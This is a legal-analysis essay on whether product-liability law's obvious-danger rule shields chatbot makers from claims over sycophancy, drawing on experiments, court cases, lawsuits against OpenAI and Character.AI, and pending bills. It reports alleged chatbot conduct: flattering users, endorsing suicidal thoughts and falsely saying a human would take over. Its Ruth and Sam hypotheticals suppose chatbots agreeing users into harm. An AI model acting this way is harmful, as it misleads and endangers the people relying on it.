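Users could try rewording their own prompts. *Ask Don't Tell*, the UK AI Security Institute's summary for general readers, advises asking "Is X true?" instead of writing "I believe X is true". But adding a question after stating an opinion may not be enough. In *This Is a Good Paper, Right?*, Parikh (2026) asked 106 models, including several from autumn 2026, about 20 personal decisions such as what to name a cat. When the user wrote "I've settled on Luna. Is it the better choice?", models said yes 24 percentage points more often than when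 the user asked only the question. The difference appeared in 105 of the 106 models.

Sounding unsure didn't help either. On average, the models agreed 48% of the time with the plain question "Is Luna the better choice?", 41% with "Luna is the better choice, right?" and 68% with "Luna is the better choice, maybe?" This complicates Dubois and colleagues' finding that certainty increases sycophancy. The experiments differ, since Parikh allowed only yes-or-no answers, and a model might read "maybe" as asking whether Luna could be the better choice. But a tentative wording that made this reading less likely also got more agreement. Developers who rewrite users' questions should therefore remove both the user's preference and any hint of how sure the user is.

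Neither experiment tested whether people make better decisions with less sycophantic replies. Dubois and colleagues used single AI-written messages, and they warn that rewriting could subtly change what a user meant or make replies less comforting when comfort is appropriate. People may also like the resulting replies less, as they did with the accuracy-first chatbot in Naveed and Fain's experiment. Even if rewriting a question hides the user's opinion about a quarrel, the other person's account is still missing.

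## How the law on obvious dangers applies to chatbots

In the United States, a person injured by a product can sue its maker for failing to warn of a danger, for designing the product badly, or for both. If the danger was obvious, the warning claim usually fails, but the design claim can still succeed.

Product liability is mostly state law, so the rules vary. Many courts draw on the *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability* (1998), a summary of the law by the American Law Institute, an organization of judges, lawyers and professors. Under section 2, a product is defective if reasonable warnings could have reduced a foreseeable risk and the product was not reasonably safe without them. But according to comment j on that section, sellers generally don't have to warn about risks that "should be obvious to, or generally known by, foreseeable product users".

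The comment gives two main reasons. Warning people about a risk they already recognize is unlikely to make them safer, and too many such warnings may lead them to ignore the ones that matter. Both are claims about how people behave, so experiments can test them.

### How specific the danger has to be

A danger can be obvious on sight, like the edge of a kitchen knife, or merely well known, like the harm from heavy drinking. A chatbot's false answers usually look like its true ones, so a company has to argue mainly that the danger is well known.

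Courts apply an objective test, asking whether an ordinary user would recognize the danger. A plaintiff's own naivety or expertise doesn't change whether the danger counts as obvious. Even if the danger wasn't obvious to ordinary users, an AI researcher who sued might lose because a warning would have told the researcher nothing new. When reasonable people could disagree about whether a danger was obvious, the jury decides.

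Whether a danger counts as obvious often depends on how narrowly the court describes it, as two Texas cases about alcohol show. In *Brune v. Brown Forman* (1988), an 18-year-old student died after drinking tequila. The appeals court let the case go forward because people who know that alcohol makes them drunk may not know that one bout of drinking can kill them. In *Joseph E. Seagram & Sons v. McGuire* (1991), the Texas Supreme Court held that distillers didn't have to warn about alcoholism, because people generally know that prolonged heavy drinking can cause it.

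The polls show that most Americans accept that AI makes mistakes, but that belief is about as general as "alcohol is bad for you". It doesn't establish that they know a chatbot tends to side with whoever is asking.

A warning can also tell people how to avoid a danger they already recognize. In *Liriano v. Hobart* (1999), a 17-year-old had lost his hand in a commercial meat grinder after his employer removed the safety guard. A federal appeals court upheld the verdict against the manufacturer. Judge Guido Calabresi reasoned that someone who knows meat grinders are dangerous may still not know that guards exist and that it is unsafe to work without one. Likewise, people who know that chatbots flatter users may not know that they can reduce the flattery by asking a question without first giving their own opinion.

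### Obvious dangers and bad designs

Courts used to be harsher on people who were hurt by dangers they could see. In *Campo v. Scofield* (1950), New York's highest court rejected a claim by a man whose hands had been caught in an onion-topping machine, because the danger was obvious. That rule gave manufacturers a reason to leave dangers in plain view, and the same court abandoned it in *Micallef v. Miehle* (1976). A printing-press operator had reached into a running press, knowing the risk, and the court held that the manufacturer could still be liable if it should have fitted a guard.

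Most states now treat obviousness as one factor in judging a design. The 1998 Restatement goes further. Under comment l, a company that can reasonably design a risk out of a product can't leave much of that risk in place and warn about it instead. Safety engineers follow the same order, designing out risks first and then warning about those that remain.

This helps people who sue over flattery or hidden sales instructions more than people who sue over hallucinations. A plaintiff usually has to point to a reasonable alternative design, and nobody knows how to build a chatbot that never invents a fact. In a case about flattery, the company could argue that some users want a supportive chatbot and that a colder one might serve them worse.

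### Children as ordinary users

A danger can count as obvious even though the child it injured didn't understand it, if the product's ordinary user is an adult. A federal appeals court applying Michigan law reasoned this way in *Kirk v. Hanes* (1994), where a disposable cigarette lighter had set a child's clothes on fire. In *Swix v. Daisy Manufacturing* (2004), the same court, again applying Michigan law, judged the danger of an air rifle from a child's point of view because children were its typical users.

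California courts may be sympathetic to children too. In *Bunch v. Hoffinger Industries* (2004), a state appeals court upheld a verdict for a girl who had dived into a shallow pool at 11, although the manufacturer argued that the danger was obvious.

A general-purpose chatbot is harder to classify than a lighter or an air rifle because many adults and many teenagers use it. A court could treat 14-year-olds as ordinary users of a companion app full of cartoon characters, but not of a chatbot sold mainly to offices.

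### Whether anyone would have heeded the warning

Even when a company should have warned, the plaintiff has to show that a warning would have prevented the harm. This is hard to prove, especially if the user has died. Courts in some states, including Texas and New Jersey, therefore presume that the user would have read and followed an adequate warning, unless the company produces evidence that they wouldn't have. Lawyers call this the heeding presumption.

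Suppose a warning would have saved 40 of every 100 people whom a chatbot harms, but nobody can tell which 40. Without the presumption or better evidence, all 100 would lose, because each has only a 40% chance of having been saved and civil cases require more than 50%. Under the presumption, the court starts by assuming that a warning would have saved each of them.

Many of the private suits against OpenAI are in California, where plaintiffs may not be able to rely on this presumption. In *Motus v. Pfizer* (2001), a case about an antidepressant and a suicide, a federal judge declined to apply it under California law.

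The experiments on warnings give the presumption mixed support. Labels that named each manipulative tactic worked well, as did a short warning about political persuasion, but labels about flattery and a notice about mistakes had little or no clear effect. The presumption concerns an *adequate* warning, so a plaintiff can propose something better than a banner. The company can reply that it couldn't have provided the most effective labels, because those labels relied on the chatbot announcing its manipulative plan in advance.

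These results are also evidence about whether the danger is obvious. If Orchinik and Rand's short paragraph halved persuasion, readers either hadn't known what it told them or hadn't had it in mind. Either way, the warning added something, which undercuts the first reason for the rule in comment j. The flattery labels are harder to interpret. They may have failed because people already knew that chatbots flatter, or because knowing doesn't help. A claim about warnings could fail under either explanation, because the danger would be obvious under the first and a warning wouldn't have prevented the harm under the second. But the second explanation would strengthen a claim about design.

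### What courts have decided about chatbots

The best-known American ruling came in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a lawsuit over the death of 14-year-old Sewell Setzer. In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway refused to dismiss most of the case, including the claims about warnings. She treated the app as a product for claims about its design, but not for claims about the ideas its characters expressed. She also declined to hold, at that stage, that the Constitution protects a chatbot's output as speech.

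At this stage, a judge assumes that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true, so the ruling didn't establish that the app was dangerous or that it caused Setzer's death. Character.AI and its co-defendant Google agreed to settle in January 2026, before any jury had decided whether the dangers were obvious.

The suits against OpenAI had produced mainly procedural rulings. The Superior Court of California's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026) grouped several of them, including the Raine family's, into one proceeding. According to the National Law Review, the plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusions and endorsed suicidal thoughts, and that OpenAI released it without adequately testing the effects of its "sycophantic design".

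Zane Shamblin's parents allege that ChatGPT displayed a message about handing the conversation over to a human, but didn't connect him to anyone and continued the conversation itself (McGuireWoods, 2025). If that is true, a user in crisis could have believed that help was coming. Even someone who knows that chatbots get facts wrong might not suspect a message like that.

OpenAI denies responsibility for Raine's death. In a court filing, it partly blames his "failure to heed warnings, obtain help, or otherwise exercise reasonable care", as quoted in *OpenAI denies allegations that ChatGPT is to blame for a teenager's suicide*, on the site 1001rss. It also blames other people's failure to respond to his distress. The company says he told ChatGPT that he had had suicidal thoughts for years before using it, Bloomberg Law reports. These are arguments about what caused his death, and a company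 can make them whether or not the danger was obvious.

In April 2026, federal judge Seeborg let a wrongful-death suit against OpenAI proceed alongside a related case in state court. Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* reports that he said failure to warn depends on the particular risks a defendant knew about, which may differ between self-harm and harm to others. He was deciding only whether both cases could continue. But if the company's knowledge has to be about a particular risk, it would be odd to judge the user's knowledge by a general statement that chatbots make mistakes.

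Eight states sued OpenAI on October 14, 2026, after Florida sued in June. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the eight states mainly accuse the company of making unfounded claims of safety, and also of falsely presenting its product as "trustworthy and reliable". They cite sycophancy and imitated emotion as evidence that OpenAI manipulates users to keep them engaged. These are allegations, but if the states prove them, OpenAI will find it harder to argue that everyone knew about the product's faults, because it told the public the product was reliable.

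### Two bills with an age limit

Two American bills would write the obviousness rule into laws about AI. One is Durbin and Hawley's federal AI LEAD Act (S. 2937), and the other is Maryland's House Bill 712, introduced in February 2026 (Maryland General Assembly, *Civil Actions*, 2026).

| | AI LEAD Act | Maryland HB 712 |
|---|---|---|
| When a company is excused for not warning | The risk was open and obvious, given what ordinary users know | The user knew of the danger or should have, or it was or should have been open and obvious to them |
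| Younger users | Under 18, the law presumes the risk was not obvious | Under 17, the company can't use this defense |
| The user's own carelessness | No specific rule | Reduces compensation but doesn't rule it out |
| Last recorded step | Referral to the Senate Judiciary Committee, September 2025 | House committee hearing, February 2026 |

The law firm Leake & Andersson, in *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers*, considers the federal bill's rules on warnings close to traditional product law. The main difference is how the bill treats minors. Its text, printed in the Congressional Record (2025), doesn't specify what evidence would overcome the presumption, so a company might try to show that a particular 17-year-old understood the risk. In Maryland, a company could raise the defense against any 17-year-old but never against a 16-year-old, even one who understood the risk well.

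The federal bill would also void terms of use that waive users' rights or unreasonably limit the company's liability. That might weaken defenses based on terms of use, like the one in the Raine case, although a rule against using ChatGPT for self-harm isn't clearly a waiver. The bill doesn't include a heeding presumption, so the plaintiff would have to prove that the missing warning caused the harm.

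Maryland's bill would give companies another defense. A court would presume that a product was not defective if its developer had tested it, reduced foreseeable risks as far as possible and disclosed them to users. If minors were likely to use the product, the developer would also have to consider and reduce the risks to them. But the bill would also help careless users. Under Maryland's current law, any fault by the injured person, "however slight", defeats a negligence claim (Maryland Department of Legislative Services, *Fiscal and Policy Note*, 2026). A user who ignored a banner and didn't check an answer could lose for that reason alone, even if the danger wasn't obvious.

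Neither bill is close to becoming law. Maryland's legislature adjourned in April 2026, and its list of bills showed no progress on HB 712 after the February hearing. Unfinished bills there don't carry over to the next year. The federal bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first.

### Disclosure duties, bans and the European rule

California's SB 243, which took effect in January 2026, requires operators of companion chatbots to tell users that the chatbot isn't human if a reasonable person would otherwise believe it was (California Legislature, *CA SB243*). This is a kind of obviousness rule, since a company owes no notice if everyone can tell. When the operator knows that a user is a minor, it must disclose that the chatbot is AI even if that is obvious, and remind the user at least every three hours to take a break.

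The law firm Skadden points out in *New California 'Companion Chatbot' Law Imposes Disclosure, Safety Protocol and Annual Reporting Requirements* (2025) that the law doesn't explain how to apply the reasonable-person test. The firm suggests telling users that the chatbot is AI even if many would realize it. Platforms must also disclose that companion chatbots may not suit some minors, which gives parents a hint but doesn't name a danger. In Ibrahim and colleagues' experiment, telling adults that a flattering chatbot was AI had no detectable effect on them, so the AI notice probably does little against flattery.

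New York's legislature has chosen a ban, bill S9051B, which would prohibit AI companions from using certain features with anyone under 18. Fox Rothschild, a law firm, lists "flattery or sycophancy" among them. Others include implying that the AI is human or has a relationship with the user. A ban depends on whether companies can tell warranted praise from flattery and identify users under 18, not on whether teenagers can recognize flattery. The state attorney general would enforce the law and write rules for verifying ages, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbots For Minors To Face New Restrictions in NY Bill*. The Business Council of New York State objects that the bill would in effect shut minors out of increasingly essential tools.

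Both houses passed the bill, and Governor Kathy Hochul had until the end of 2026 to decide on it, according to MultiState's *New York Passes Sweeping AI Legislation Targeting Chatbots and Pricing* (2026).

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, due to apply from December 9, 2026, expressly covers software, including AI. It has no separate exemption for obvious dangers. Courts will ask whether a product provides the safety that people are entitled to expect, considering its instructions, its foreseeable uses and the needs of its intended users. A warning can affect those expectations, but under the directive's recitals it can't make an otherwise defective product safe. The directive also covers medically recognized psychological harm, which matters for cases about companion chatbots.

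### An adult with a sore leg

Ruth, a hypothetical 52-year-old, has a sore calf and is short of breath after a long flight. She tells a chatbot that she has probably pulled a muscle and is out of shape. It agrees and suggests rest and stretching, without mentioning that a blood clot can cause the same symptoms. She waits three days and then collapses with a clot in her lungs. Throughout the conversation, the app displayed a notice under the chat window that the chatbot could make mistakes.

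Ruth's case is hypothetical, but a Florida pastor makes a similar allegation in a lawsuit against OpenAI. According to Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*, he claims that inaccurate advice from ChatGPT, often mixed with spiritual guidance, led him to delay care until he had a massive pulmonary embolism.

The company's lawyers would argue that the chatbot made the kind of mistake everyone knows AI makes. It gave a wrong answer about a medical question, and ordinary adults know that it isn't a doctor. They would add that Ruth could have called a nurse, and that if the law required a separate warning for every condition a chatbot might miss, the list would be so long that nobody would read it.

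Ruth's lawyers would describe the danger more narrowly. She knew that the chatbot could be wrong, but not that it tended to agree with her guesses, or that a sensible-sounding reply might leave out the one thing she needed to know. A carmaker can't excuse selling bad brakes by saying that everyone knows brakes can fail. The company would answer that Ruth had three days to get a second opinion, whereas a driver whose brakes fail halfway down a hill has no time to get one.

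To help decide between these descriptions, the lawyers could give the same chatbot Ruth's symptoms many times, with and without her guess about the muscle. If it usually mentioned a clot without the guess but left it out with the guess, the danger was undue agreement, which a notice about mistakes didn't describe. If it missed the clot either way, this was an ordinary error, and the company would have a good argument that adults already know chatbots make those. Ruth could still claim that a reasonably designed chatbot would have told anyone short of breath to seek urgent care.

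### A 14-year-old with a companion

Now imagine Sam, who is 14 and has fallen out with his friends. Every night for four months he talks about it to a companion chatbot, which tells him they never valued him and that it understands him better than they do. He stops seeing them and quits his swimming team, and a doctor eventually diagnoses severe depression. The app reminded him every three hours that it was artificial, and a banner told him it could make mistakes.

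If his family is right, Sam was hurt by months of agreement from a chatbot that had only his side of the story. "AI makes mistakes" describes this danger poorly, because Sam had no false fact to look up and the chatbot may have been right that his friends had treated him badly. The three-hour reminder didn't describe the danger either.

The company could argue that even a 14-year-old knows an app is no substitute for friends. It could also argue that lonely teenagers both use companions more and become depressed more often, so Sam might have withdrawn anyway. The second argument is stronger. The company would start at a disadvantage in arguing obviousness under the federal bill, and would not have that defense under Maryland's. If neither bill applied, much would depend on whether the court compared the app to the lighter or to the air rifle.

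Sam's family would have more trouble showing that a warning would have helped. Labels about flattery had little effect on adults, and nobody has run a comparable experiment on teenagers. The family's best argument is probably that the company should have warned his parents. Unlike Sam, they weren't enjoying the flattery, and they could have responded to a warning by deleting the app, as Megan Garcia says she would have done. The presumption that people heed warnings seems more realistic for them than for him, although many parents have read alarming stories about phones and still let their children have them.

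In a claim about the design, the family would have to show that the company could reasonably have built a companion that agreed less and that this would have reduced the risk to Sam, but not that anyone would have heeded a warning. If New York's bill became law, a company that gave a 14-year-old there a flattering companion would be breaking it.
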